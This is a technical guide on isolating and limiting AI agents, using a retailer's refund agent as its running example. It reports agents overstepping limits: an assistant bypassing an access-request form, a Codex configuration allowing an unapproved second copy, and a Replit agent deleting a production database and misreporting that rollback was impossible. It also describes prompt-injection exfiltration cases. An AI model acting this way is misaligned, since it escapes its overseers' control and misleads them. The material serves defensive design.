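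The script then tries to open the token. This fails if the sandbox exposes only a work folder and the token is stored elsewhere. The work folder needs some protection too, because programs outside the sandbox may later load settings or code from it. Anthropic therefore blocks changes to certain configuration and startup files, even in folders where commands can otherwise write.

The retailer could also put the whole shell in a container, which has its own file system and list of processes but uses the host computer's kernel. A flaw in that kernel could therefore expose the host. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on a hypervisor, the software that divides a physical computer into several virtual ones. Even if the script took full control of the virtual machine, the hypervisor would separate it from the host.

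Finally, the script tries to contact the stranger. On Linux, Claude Code runs sandboxed commands in a separate network space with no outside connection. They can connect out only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests to destinations on an allowed list. The stranger's address isn't on the list, so the request fails. Programs that can't use the proxy, including most database clients, can't connect even to allowed destinations.

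| Layer | What it stops | What it still shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | Blocked system calls, by the command and anything it starts | The kernel, through every call still allowed |
| File-system view | Access to files outside the chosen folders | The chosen folders and any secrets in them |
| Container | Access to the host's other files and processes | The kernel and any folders made available inside |
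| Virtual machine | The same, and direct use of the host's kernel | The hypervisor, the hardware and any folders made available inside |
| Network proxy | Connections to unlisted destinations | A connection to every listed destination |

File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that without network limits, an agent under an attacker's influence could send out any secret it can read. Without file limits, it could change the system to restore its network access.

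### Choosing how much to isolate

An organisation can isolate an agent with the operating system's sandbox, a container, a virtual machine or a separate machine. Stronger isolation usually takes longer to start and makes it harder for the agent to reach the files it needs.

| Choice | Strength | Start-up cost | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Shares the host's kernel and often lets commands read most of its files | Very low | The agent uses the tools already on the computer, though some don't work inside |
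| Container | Shares the kernel but has its own file system | Low to moderate | Somebody has to install the tools and make the files available |
| Virtual machine | Has its own kernel | Higher, because a whole operating system has to start and needs memory | As for a container, with more to maintain |
| Separate machine | Shares no hardware or files with the user's computer | Depends on whether a machine is already running | Somebody has to copy the work there and bring the results back |

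Haugland writes that Cursor rejected the stronger options on Macs. Containers would have limited the agent to Linux programs, and virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory. Cursor chose Apple's Seatbelt sandbox instead. Apple introduced Seatbelt in 2007 and deprecated it in 2016, but major applications such as Chrome still use it.

Anthropic chose different sandboxes for different users. Claude Code has an operating-system sandbox, partly because most of its users are developers who can judge a command when the agent asks to run it outside the sandbox. Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine because its users often can't make that judgement. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable when the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the loop that calls the model outside and kept code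 execution inside.

A sandbox's strength also depends on who can grant exceptions. Software outside Claude Code's sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it, so a persuasive prompt or a tired user's click can let a command run outside it. The original Cowork design had no component that could make such an exception. Anthropic found that standard hypervisors and system-call filters held up well, while the parts it had built itself failed.

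The refund agent reads messages from strangers, and nobody watches each command it runs, so a virtual machine with no exceptions to its isolation would suit it. The start-up time matters little if the machine runs all day. The retailer should use standard isolation software where it can and keep its own additions small.

### Keeping credentials outside

Code running in a sandbox can read any credential inside it. Moving a credential into a secrets manager, a service that stores passwords and keys, doesn't help if the manager then copies it into the sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends keeping credentials for other companies' services outside the sandbox and, where possible, having a broker add them to approved requests.

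Anthropic's web version of Claude Code keeps the token for GitHub, a service that stores code, outside the sandbox. The program inside the sandbox has a limited credential for Anthropic's proxy instead, so someone who stole that credential would not have the GitHub token. When the agent tries to upload changes, the proxy checks the credential and the content of the request, including whether the changes are going to the permitted branch of the project. It then attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub.

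Claude Code can also give sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of a secret. The proxy swaps in the real secret only on requests to chosen destinations. It has to decrypt the traffic to do this, using a feature that Anthropic describes as experimental.

A broker prevents the agent from copying a credential, but the agent can still use the credential through approved requests. If the retailer's proxy attached the shared token to every database request, the agent could delete orders without having the token. To prevent this, either the proxy has to check what each request would do, or the credential has to permit fewer actions.

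### What two coding agents do by default

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the defaults for Codex. For agents running on a user's own computer, the table compares these defaults with the ones Anthropic documents for Claude Code.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until someone turns it on | On |
| Where commands can write | The working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | The current workspace, including temporary folders |
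| Network | No approved destinations at first; in the standard mode, the user decides on each new one | Off |
| Commands that need more access | Can run outside the sandbox, usually after approval | Need approval |

Codex may start in read-only mode until the user says she trusts the folder. In the cloud version, the agent runs in a container on OpenAI's servers. A setup phase can use the network and any secrets the user has supplied. The system removes the secrets before the agent starts work, and by default the agent has no internet access.

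Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the whole computer, including files that contain credentials, unless someone blocks access to those files. Cursor also lets its agent read files outside the workspace without approval by default. These defaults are convenient because programs need files from many places, but they rely on the network limit to protect any secrets the agent can read. A company that wants stronger protection has to list the files to hide.

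Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and the local programs that connect it to other services run with the user's full access. A user who wants one boundary around all of these has to run Claude Code itself inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program.

If Claude Code can't start its sandbox, for example because a component is missing, it runs commands without one by default. An administrator who relies on the sandbox therefore needs to turn it on, make Claude Code refuse to start without it, and stop the agent from retrying blocked commands outside it. Anthropic provides a setting for each.

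### Effects on prompts and task success

Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Haugland reports that Cursor's sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than its other agents. The figures aren't directly comparable because prompts and stops are different measures.

Both companies hoped that people would pay more attention if the agent asked less often. In Anthropic's usage data, users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic connects this with declining attention, though some of the approved requests must have been harmless. The figures are good evidence that sandboxing reduces interruptions, but they don't measure how carefully people read the remaining prompts or how much harm the sandbox prevented.

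There is less evidence about task success. When Cursor first tested its sandbox, agents often repeated a blocked command without asking for more access. Its engineers changed the error messages to name the restriction responsible and sometimes suggest asking for permission. Haugland says performance on Cursor's internal tests then "improved significantly", but gives no number. It isn't clear whether sandboxed agents then completed as many tasks as unsandboxed ones. The lesson for the retailer is to tell the agent why a command failed, so that it doesn't keep trying.

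### What a sandbox can't limit

A sandbox limits what code can do on a machine, but not what an authorised call does at a remote service. When the refund agent requests a £400 refund, its tool sends a valid request to the payment provider, which moves the money on its own systems. Putting the tool in a virtual machine wouldn't stop the refund, because the tool would still need permission to contact the provider.

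The same limit applies to allowed destinations. Cowork had to contact Anthropic's servers, so they were on its list. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could make the agent upload other files to an attacker's account on those servers. Anthropic said the sandbox had worked perfectly even though the data was exfiltrated. The proxy let the uploads through because it checked only the destination, which was allowed.

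Anthropic now treats allowing a destination as permission for everything the agent could do there. It fixed the problem with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token. Companies can also write narrower network rules. Docker, which makes container software, lets them specify the type of web request and the path as well as the hostname, so they can allow only part of a service. If the refund agent needed to check deliveries, for example, the retailer could allow tracking requests to the courier's website but not uploads.

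### Common failures and what they leave in the logs

| Failure | Example | What the logs show |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong setting | The sandbox didn't start, or somebody opened the whole network to allow one download | Successful commands or connections that the sandbox should have refused |
| An allowed destination that relays data | The agent uploads files to a stranger's account at an approved service | A successful request to an approved destination |
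| A mounted secret | A folder that the sandbox shares with the host contains a key | Perhaps an ordinary file read, and later an unfamiliar login at the service that accepts the key |

In Codex, for example, turning on network access without its separate proxy gives commands unrestricted outbound access. Wrong network settings have also caused problems in evaluations of agents. This kind of mistake is easy to overlook because everything still works. Anthropic suggests testing the sandbox by having the agent run commands that should be blocked. The retailer could do this every time the agent starts and raise an alarm if any of the commands succeed.

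An upload to the wrong account is harder to find, because a proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic may log the destination but not the account that received the data. The retailer would need the remote service's records, or a proxy that checks the account before forwarding the request. It should also search the folders it shares with the agent for secrets before the agent starts, since many systems don't log every file read.

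Isolation can also hide activity from the people who monitor it. Companies testing Cowork found that their security software couldn't inspect the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. Codex can export records of approvals and tool results, but somebody has to turn this on.

### The refund agent in a sandbox

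The retailer runs the shell in a sandbox where it can see only one work folder, which contains neither the shared token nor the nightly backup. The retailer also blocks the shell's network access. The order-database tool runs outside the sandbox with its own login, which the shell can't read.

Either change alone would leave a gap. If only the network were blocked, the agent could still read the token in the shell and email it to someone. If the token were moved but the network left open, the shell could still send out any customer details that reached the work folder.

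| Outcome | Route through the shell | Route through the other tools |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Email all customers | Closed | The database tool supplies the addresses and the email tool accepts them |
| 9. Export the customer table | Closed | The database tool reads the rows and the email tool sends them out |
| 10. Delete order records | Closed | The database tool deletes them |
| 11. Change the refund limits | Closed | The database tool rewrites them |
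| 12. Create a new credential | Closed | None |

R falls from ten outcomes to nine, {1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11}, and the excess reach falls from five to four. Removing the shell completely would have given the retailer the same R, but this way the agent can still use the shell to read receipts. The agent also can't delete the nightly backup any more, so outcome 10 is no longer final.

The small change in R understates the value of closing these routes. Before, the agent could use the shell to get around any restriction on the database tool. Now, if the retailer removes the tool's permission to delete orders, the agent can't delete them.

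## Granting narrow access through credentials, tool scopes and policy gates

The sandbox closed every route through the shell, but the refund agent can still use its email and database tools to email all customers, export the customer table, delete orders and change the refund limits. The agent needs both tools for its work, so the retailer has to reduce what it can do with them.

### Three places to narrow a grant

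If a ticket contains a hidden instruction for the agent to email every customer, the retailer can stop the request in three places before any email goes out.

The earliest place to limit the agent is the tool's interface. The current email tool accepts any list of addresses. Engineers could rewrite it to accept only a message and take the address from the customer record for the open ticket. The agent could still write any message, but it would have no field for entering another recipient.

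If the tool accepts the call, the request goes to a **policy gate**, a component outside the model that applies fixed rules to allow or refuse each action. A gate can use facts that a single tool lacks, such as the total the agent has refunded today across all orders.

The remote service then checks the credential. If the database login permits only reading, the database rejects a deletion even when a mistake in the tool or the gate lets the request through.

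| Place | What a limit there can depend on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | The values the agent supplies in one call | The agent reaches the same service by another route |
| Policy gate | The task, earlier calls and running totals | A call bypasses the gate, or a rule is wrong |
| Credential | The account, and the operations and records it covers | It covers more than the task needs |

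Any limit the remote service can enforce is best set there, because the service checks every request, however the agent sends it. Often the service can't enforce the limit. The mail service, for example, has no record of which ticket the agent is answering, so the retailer has to restrict recipients in the tool or the gate.

### Access lists and capability grants

Most services decide requests by checking an access list of who may use each resource. The refund agent is on the list for every order, because any order might appear in a ticket. If a customer's message mentions a stranger's order number and the agent looks it up, the database finds the agent on the list and returns the record. The agent has become a confused deputy, because it used its own access to open an order the customer chose.

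A capability grant, Hardy's remedy for the compiler, avoids this by keeping the choice of an object together with the right to use it. Dennis and Van Horn had described the idea in 1966 in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*. In their design, each running program holds a list of capabilities and can't use an object without a capability for it, even if the program knows the object's name.

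Miller's 2006 thesis, *Robust Composition*, shows the difference with two Unix commands that copy a file. With `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the user passes two names to the copying program, which opens the files itself and so runs with access to everything the user can open. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens the two files and then passes them to the program. The program needs no access to any other file, so a faulty version could damage the copy but not the user's other files.

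The retailer could treat orders the same way. When a ticket opens, the harness gives the agent a handle for the order on that ticket, and the database tool accepts handles but not order numbers. A customer can still type a stranger's order number into the ticket, but that doesn't give the agent a handle for that order.

Someone who holds a capability can pass on a weaker version of it. This is called **attenuation**. If a holder has the set of rights P and passes on the set Q, then Q must be a subset of P:

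Q ⊆ P

Suppose a supervisor can read one order and refund up to £500 on it. She can give the agent a capability to read the order and refund up to £50. The agent can give a receipt-checking program the right to read the order, but it can't give anyone a £100 refund limit.

Miller describes building the weaker version as a small program that holds the full capability and forwards only some requests. The rewritten email tool works this way, holding a credential that can send to anyone but forwarding only messages to one customer. Whoever set up the program can also switch it off, which withdraws the access without changing the original credential.

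Capabilities don't prevent an agent from making bad choices with the access it legitimately holds. An agent with handles for the right order and customer can still refund too much or make a false promise. Also, if possession alone is enough to use a token, anyone who copies it from a log can use it too. Web services have separate standards for preventing the use of copied tokens.

### One request for one dashboard

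Vivek Vuppala's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* (Biometric Update, November 2026) describes a test that shows why the service that holds a permission should enforce it. Vuppala was testing an office assistant that could file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The agent skipped the request form and tried to change the permission directly, though nobody had attacked it or told it to do this.

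Vuppala then works through a safer design with an invented employee, Emily, who asks for view access to a dashboard about a client called Acme. Her sign-in establishes who she is and her request states what she wants, but neither determines what the agent may do for her.

The agent finds the dashboard in a catalogue that shows only what Emily may discover. If two dashboards match, it asks her to choose. A policy check confirms that she works on the Acme account. After she confirms the exact request, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and one permitted action, which is to submit a single request for viewing access. This authority expires if the agent doesn't use it.

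Emily then asks the agent to skip the wait and give her access. The agent tries, but the application rejects the request because the agent's connection can only check permissions. A separate provisioning service can change them, using a credential the agent never sees. Once the approver agrees, that service reads the account, dashboard and access level from the approved record, not from the agent's description of it.

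The design also distinguishes a granted permission from working access. Emily might still be unable to open the dashboard after the grant because she lacks a licence, so the agent checks what her own account can do there. A check with a service account would show only what that account can see.

Vuppala suggests testing the design by running the agent twice with the same valid sign-in, once with the approver's decision and once without it. Emily's access should change only in the first run. This is one practitioner's design, with no measured results, but the refusal in the second run doesn't depend on whether the agent resists pressure.

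### What each web standard adds

Systems can use several standards to pass parts of Emily's grant to one another. The starting point is OAuth, which lets a person give software limited access to an account without sharing their password. The software receives a token with one or more scopes, which are labels for kinds of access.

| Standard | What it adds to Emily's request | What it leaves open |
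|---|---|---|
| OAuth scopes | A token for a kind of access, such as reading dashboards | Which dashboard, unless the service defines very narrow scopes |
| Token exchange | A new token under which the agent acts as itself, for Emily | What Emily is entitled to delegate |
| Rich Authorization Requests | A request for one action on one named dashboard | Whether the organisation should allow it |
| DPoP, a way to bind a token to its sender | Proof that the sender holds a particular key | Whether the sender is misusing its own access |
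| Transaction tokens | The details of the authorisation, carried along a chain of calls | Whether each service in the chain enforces them |

Token exchange helps avoid the common shortcut of letting the agent use the user's login. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, rules out this shortcut in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026) because nobody could tell from the logs whether the agent or the person had acted, and the agent would inherit all of the person's access. He recommends that an agent working for one person carry both identities and do only what both are allowed to do. An agent working for the business should have its own identity, with permissions for its job. His example is an agent for sorting support tickets that can read the queue but change only routing and labels. The refund agent also works for the business,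 so it should have its own account.

During token exchange, the server that issues the new token can limit its destination, resource and scope, but the server's own policy determines whether it does. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, published by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, explains this and also points out a gap in DPoP. The proof covers the type of web request and its address, but not its contents, so requests to refund £40 and £400 could go to the same address with the same proof. The harness therefore has to finalise the whole request before checking it and then send exactly that request.

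How long a credential lasts is a separate choice from how much it allows. Thakker advises against giving agents long-lived secrets and warns that a short-lived token offers little protection if the agent can also read the refresh token used to obtain new ones. He adds that a proxy that attaches credentials needs limits on both the agent and the destination.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) discussed these problems in an August 2026 post. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese article about the post, reports that NIST named transaction tokens as one way to carry authorisation through several services, and also named AuthZEN, a standard way for applications to consult an outside policy system. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* quotes the post's warning against sharing credentials,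 relying on static tokens and granting overly broad access. The retailer's original service token had at least two of these faults, because it was shared with other software and could issue new credentials.

NIST followed this with ten proposed principles on 27 October 2026, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which has three further authors. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, the tenets together ask organisations to:

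- give each agent its own accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it;
- keep its access minimal, temporary and revocable;
- involve people when the stakes rise;
- separate what the agent may do from what it decides to try;
- record its actions in a log that it can't alter and that reveals tampering.

Organisations are meant to combine the tenets according to risk. For example, preventing a confused deputy requires delegation, least privilege, a separate policy component and access decisions that follow fixed rules. Emily's assistant would meet many of these requirements because one component chooses what to attempt and another holds the permission.

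The tenets are goals for future systems, and NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all of them. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, co-author Ryan Galluzzo said at an October conference that NIST usually begins such projects when standards are more mature. NIST plans demonstrations and a practice guide with example implementations. Until then, a company that adopts the standards in the table has to decide how they fit together.

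### Deciding each action at a policy gate

A token's permissions usually stay the same while a task changes. The refund agent may reach its daily limit by the afternoon, but its token will still work. A policy gate can check current conditions, such as how much of the limit is left, before every action.

Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, give a definition of what such a gate should allow. An action is feasible if it passes every one of seven checks:

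Feasible = Auth ∧ Tool ∧ Data ∧ Budget ∧ Materialize ∧ Approval ∧ Evidence

The symbol ∧ means "and". The checks cover the identity behind the request, the tool, the data, the remaining budget, any required approval and the record that the system must keep. "Materialize" concerns long unattended jobs. Once an agent has spent much of its budget without producing anything usable, this check restricts it to actions that save a result. The gate then admits only feasible actions whose estimated risk is low enough:

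Admissible actions = {a : Feasible(a) = 1 and Risk(a) ≤ the allowed maximum}

A low risk estimate can't compensate for a failed check. Suppose the refund agent asks to pay £32 on the open ticket and passes the first six checks, but the logging system is down. The evidence check then fails, and the gate refuses the refund even though the customer is owed it.

Tripathi and colleagues combine policies by keeping only the tools that every policy allows, the smallest budget, and all requirements for approval or evidence. If company policy allows an agent to look up orders, issue refunds and send email, while the team's policy allows it to look up orders, issue refunds and cancel orders, the agent can only look up orders and issue refunds. Adding a policy can therefore never widen access. They also prove that the combination is the least restrictive one that satisfies every policy. It can still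 leave the agent unable to do its job. In this example, the agent can't email a customer or cancel an order.

Tripathi and colleagues' soundness theorem states that every action the gate admits is feasible. A companion result states that the gate admits every action that passes all the checks and the risk limit. Both follow directly from the definition of the admissible set, so they don't show that the policy is wise. If somebody types £500 where the retailer meant £50, the gate will correctly admit a £400 refund. The researchers say that their result is relative to the policy as written and that they don't claim the policy is complete.

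The gate also needs correct facts. Let c be the true situation and ĉ the description that the gate receives. The probability that the gate allows an unsafe action satisfies:

P(unsafe action allowed) ≤ P(ĉ ≠ c) + P(unsafe action allowed | ĉ = c)

The last term is the chance of a bad decision when the description is correct. If the description is wrong for 3% of actions and the gate makes a mistake in 0.1% of the remaining cases, the bound is about 3.1%. Perfecting the gate would reduce the bound only to 3%, so the retailer would do better to correct its order records and the labels on its tools.

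Tripathi and colleagues report that the gate intervened in 94.8% of events that violated policy, and that agents completed 86.9% of tasks. An intervention could be a request for approval or a restriction on the action, not only a refusal. About one violation in 19 went ahead without intervention. Because the researchers designed both the workload and the standard for judging it, the results are better evidence of how well the system follows its own rules than of how well it would withstand a determined attacker.

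### Progent and CaMeL

Two systems from 2025 have been tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark that other researchers also use. Agents carry out tasks in simulated workplace, banking, travel and messaging applications, and some of the data they read contains instructions planted by an attacker.

Progent, by Shi, He and colleagues, checks tool calls against rules about the tool and its arguments, which might allow payments only to listed recipients. People can write the rules, or a language model can draft them from the user's request, and they can change as the task proceeds. Ordinary software enforces the rules. The first version of the paper reported that Progent reduced the rate of successful attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark from 41.2% to 2.2%. A later version reported a rate of 0% with little loss of usefulness.

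These results are strong for rules that fit the tasks, but they are weaker evidence about rules written before anyone knows what users will ask. If a model drafts the rules, it can also misread the request and allow too much, and the software will enforce the faulty rules as written.

In CaMeL, by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, one model plans the whole task by writing a short program from the trusted request, without reading any untrusted data. Another model extracts information from that data but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and with who may receive it. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against a policy. The paper calls the labels "capabilities", although they describe data and don't grant access by themselves.

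For a refund, the trusted request would be the retailer's instruction to settle the ticket, and the customer's message would be untrusted data. The program might look up the order, have the restricted model classify the complaint as "faulty", "late" or "other", and refund the amount in the order record. Hidden text in the message could change the classification, but it couldn't add a step that emails all customers. The customer could still get a refund she isn't owed by falsely claiming that a kettle was faulty.

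On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. CaMeL's design makes some tasks hard, such as "do what Anna asks in her email", because the planning model has to write the program without reading the email. The guarantees also depend on policies that somebody has to write and maintain.

The results for the three systems can't be ranked because Progent's main figure counts successful attacks, CaMeL's counts completed tasks, and Tripathi and colleagues count policy violations on their own workload. But all three show that fixed checks can work without a model that reliably recognises an attack.

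### Letting earlier steps limit later ones

Once an agent has read confidential data, a call that was harmless before could leak that data. Waghmare and Sufi's software then asks for approval before such a call, while Silverlock proposes taking away the agent's ability to make it.

In Cloudflare's model, someone defines a template for each kind of task. When a task starts, the system allows only what the template, the person who launched the task and the agent's own account all permit. This sets a ceiling that the agent can't raise. Certain events, such as reading protected data, then remove further permissions. Cloudflare calls this the Trust Ratchet. If Cₖ is everything the task may do after k such events, then:

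Cₖ₊₁ ⊆ Cₖ

Permissions that the ratchet has removed return only in a newly authorised task, separated from the old one. Nobody can restore them during the current task, even by approving a request from the agent. Otherwise, hidden instructions could cause the agent to request them.

Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night, posts a summary to the finance team, and can open a support case with the processor. When the agent requests the report, the harness receives it but holds it back from the model. The system first removes the agent's access to the processor and its support desk, then waits for every enforcement point to confirm the change. If any confirmation is missing, the model never gets the report.

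The agent then reads a ledger in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. When the agent tries to follow the instruction, the harness blocks it. The agent can still post its summary, but only in a fixed format that allows numbers and no free text, so it can't hide the account history there.

The system has to remove access before the model reads the report, because an agent working on several things at once might otherwise send the data out before access is removed. The design still can't stop a leak through a destination that remains open, and it fails if some route bypasses the harness and the network controls. Silverlock presents an architecture and an example, but no measurements of how often it stops attacks or interrupts ordinary work.

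It also assumes one effective authority for each task. Silverlock considers an agent that serves both Alice, who may see revenue figures, and Bob, who may not. If the agent includes the figures in a summary for Alice and reuses that summary for Bob, it leaks them. Limiting the agent to what both may see would protect the figures but make it less useful to Alice. Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that solves this end to end, and suggests separate tasks for separate people in the meantime. The refund agent has the same problem if it remembers one customer's address while answering another.

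### What narrow grants cost

Someone has to write every narrow grant, and mistakes that make a grant too narrow are usually easier to notice because work stops and people complain. A grant that is too broad causes no visible problem until something goes wrong. Silverlock observes that policy owners may grant too much simply to avoid support tickets.

Templates reduce the work because each one covers a kind of task rather than a single run. The retailer can write one template for refund tickets and use it thousands of times. A company whose coding agent does something different every day gets less use from each template, so it may reasonably settle for broader grants inside a stronger sandbox.

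Records of past runs can show where a template needs changing, but someone has to interpret them. A permission that nobody has used for months may be unnecessary, or it may exist for a rare recovery. Repeated refusals may mean that the template lacks a necessary permission or that an attacker keeps trying. Under Cloudflare's model, suggested changes therefore go to a policy owner, and approved changes apply only to future tasks.

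The strongest argument against narrow grants is that they block legitimate steps nobody foresaw. CaMeL's lower completion rate shows that this happens, and Silverlock expects a broad ratchet policy to refuse harmless actions as well as harmful ones. The argument is weaker for the refund agent, because its job is repetitive and a clerk can handle any ticket that doesn't fit. An unnecessary refusal might delay a customer by a day, but nobody can recall an exported customer table.

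### The refund agent with narrower tools

The retailer ties each tool to the open ticket. The harness supplies the ticket number, so the agent can't change it. The warehouse firm provides the access that the head of customer service requested, and engineers build a cancellation tool that uses it.

| Tool | What the agent supplies | What the tool or gate checks | What the credential allows |
|---|---|---|---|
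| Email | The message | The recipient is the ticket's customer, at the address on file | Sending from the refunds mailbox |
| Order database | Nothing | The order and customer belong to the ticket | Reading orders and contact details |
| Refund | The amount | The order belongs to the ticket, and total refunds don't exceed what the customer paid | Refunds up to £500 an order |
| Cancellation | Nothing | The order belongs to the ticket and hasn't shipped | Cancelling orders, with no other access to the warehouse system |

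The agent can no longer email all customers (outcome 8), because it can't choose the recipient. It can't export the customer table (9), because it can read only one customer's details and send them only to her. The database now refuses to delete orders (10) or change the refund limits (11). The new tool makes it possible to cancel an unshipped order (6). The reachable set is now:

R = {1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7} = A

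Both R − A and A − R are empty.

The limits on outcomes 8 and 9 depend on the retailer's own code, because the mail credential would still allow a message to anyone and the database login can still read every customer's record. A fault in either tool could therefore return outcome 8 or 9 to R. The retailer could reduce this risk by issuing a separate database token for each ticket, limited to one order, if its database can enforce that limit. The limits on outcomes 10 and 11 are firmer because the database itself rejects the changes.

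The harness also has to clear the agent's history and work folder between tickets. Otherwise, an attacker could open a ticket and persuade the agent to email him details it remembered from earlier customers. By repeating this, he could collect the 100 customers' details that count as outcome 9, even though every email went to the customer on the ticket.

Outcome 4, a refund between £50 and £500, is in both sets, but the agent can reach it without the supervisor approval the retailer requires.

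## Deciding which actions need a second decision

The refund agent can still pay a £200 refund without asking anyone. Removing outcome 4 from R would stop this, but it would also deny the refund to customers who are entitled to it. The retailer needs a control that allows the refund but prevents the agent from paying it alone.

An approval does this by keeping the outcome in R but requiring two parties to produce it. Chen and colleagues found that 279 outcomes need a reviewer in Codex's approval modes. An approval works only if every route to the outcome goes through the approver. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI report finding a configuration file that always allowed a command for starting a second Codex with approvals turned off. The first Codex could have given that copy any work a reviewer might refuse.

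### Two questions

Requests for outcomes outside A shouldn't go to an approver. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a sequence in which fixed rules first block dangerous actions, other rules allow low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. If the refund agent asks to export the customer table, the rules block the request before a tired supervisor can approve it. Silverlock likewise lets a person release a high-risk action within the task's limits, but not widen those limits.

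Inside A, two questions settle most cases. Can someone undo the consequence? And is the action within a limit that the organisation fixed beforehand?

| | Within the limit | Beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | The agent acts alone (a £32 refund) | One person approves (a £200 refund) |
| Not recoverable | The agent acts alone if the limit keeps the worst case small (an email to the ticket's customer); otherwise one person approves | Two people approve (erasing a customer's records at her request) |

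Irreversible actions within a limit are the hardest to place. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a university lecture, is stricter than this table and lists sending an email among the actions that need a person's approval. If an agent answers hundreds of customers a day, a supervisor couldn't read every email properly. Fixing the recipient and holding each email in an outbox for half an hour probably protects customers better. An agent that posted to the retailer's public accounts would be different, because a single post within its daily limit could do serious damage.

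### A sound approval, step by step

An approval should cover one exact action in one exact situation. Suppose a customer spent £400 on an order and wants £180 back for a faulty coffee machine.

1. The agent prepares a request to refund £180 on that order to the original card. The refund service saves the request but doesn't pay it.
2. A supervisor sees the order, the amount, any earlier refunds and what the payment will do. The service takes these from its own records, not from the agent's description.
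3. She signs an approval containing a digest of the request, her identity, an expiry time and a number that works only once. A digest is a short string computed from the content, so changing £180 to £380 produces a different digest.
4. Just before paying, the service computes the digest again and checks that the facts she relied on still hold. If anything has changed, it stops and prepares a new request.
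5. The service makes the payment once, marks the number as used, and records the payment provider's reference.

| What is missing | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| An exact request | The supervisor approves "sort out this order", and the agent chooses the amount |
| Facts from an independent record | The agent describes a full refund as a partial one |
| The digest | She approves £180, and the service pays £380 |
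| The second check | A clerk refunds the machine by phone while the request waits, and the customer gets the money twice |
| Single use | The agent resends the request after a time-out, and one approval releases two payments |
| A record of the result | Staff have only the agent's account of what happened |

An agent can be wrong about whether its action can be undone. According to UT Austin, the Replit agent that deleted a production database in 2025 claimed that rollback was impossible, but restoring the data worked.

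All these steps are useless if the agent can approve its own requests. It could do so if its browser can open the approval page under the supervisor's login, or if its shell can read her signing key. NIST's post *Back to the Future* (27 August 2026) describes another way, which uses a common protocol for connecting agents to tools. The protocol lets an agent ask the user for more information during a task, so an agent could ask for the supervisor's password and then impersonate her. The supervisor should approve requests on a page the agent can't open, using a key that never leaves her device. A request she hasn't answered has to wait, even if she is away.

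### What the approver needs to see

Even a securely signed approval gives little protection if the request leaves out information the approver needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note make the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, and the problem is visible only in the file's history.

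The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny such requests. Each person used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
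| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the further gain from organising it is uncertain. After adjustment, the last screen reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. The participants were unpaid volunteers in a simulation, so a supervisor who knows the business may do better.

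*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should also show whether an action is recoverable. For a refund, the screen could show how late that evening staff can still cancel the payment.

### Approval fatigue

NIST compares overused approvals to an attack in which criminals send someone repeated sign-in requests until he approves one without thinking. An agent that asks too often teaches its user to do the same, even with no attacker involved. The record of his approval is then much less useful, because it shows that he clicked "allow" but not that he understood what he was allowing.

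Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which isn't subject to fatigue, approves 99.1% of the requests it receives, and Trębacz and colleagues treat this as a sign that the reviewer is usable. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. A better measure is how many harmful requests get through, which testers can only find out by planting some.

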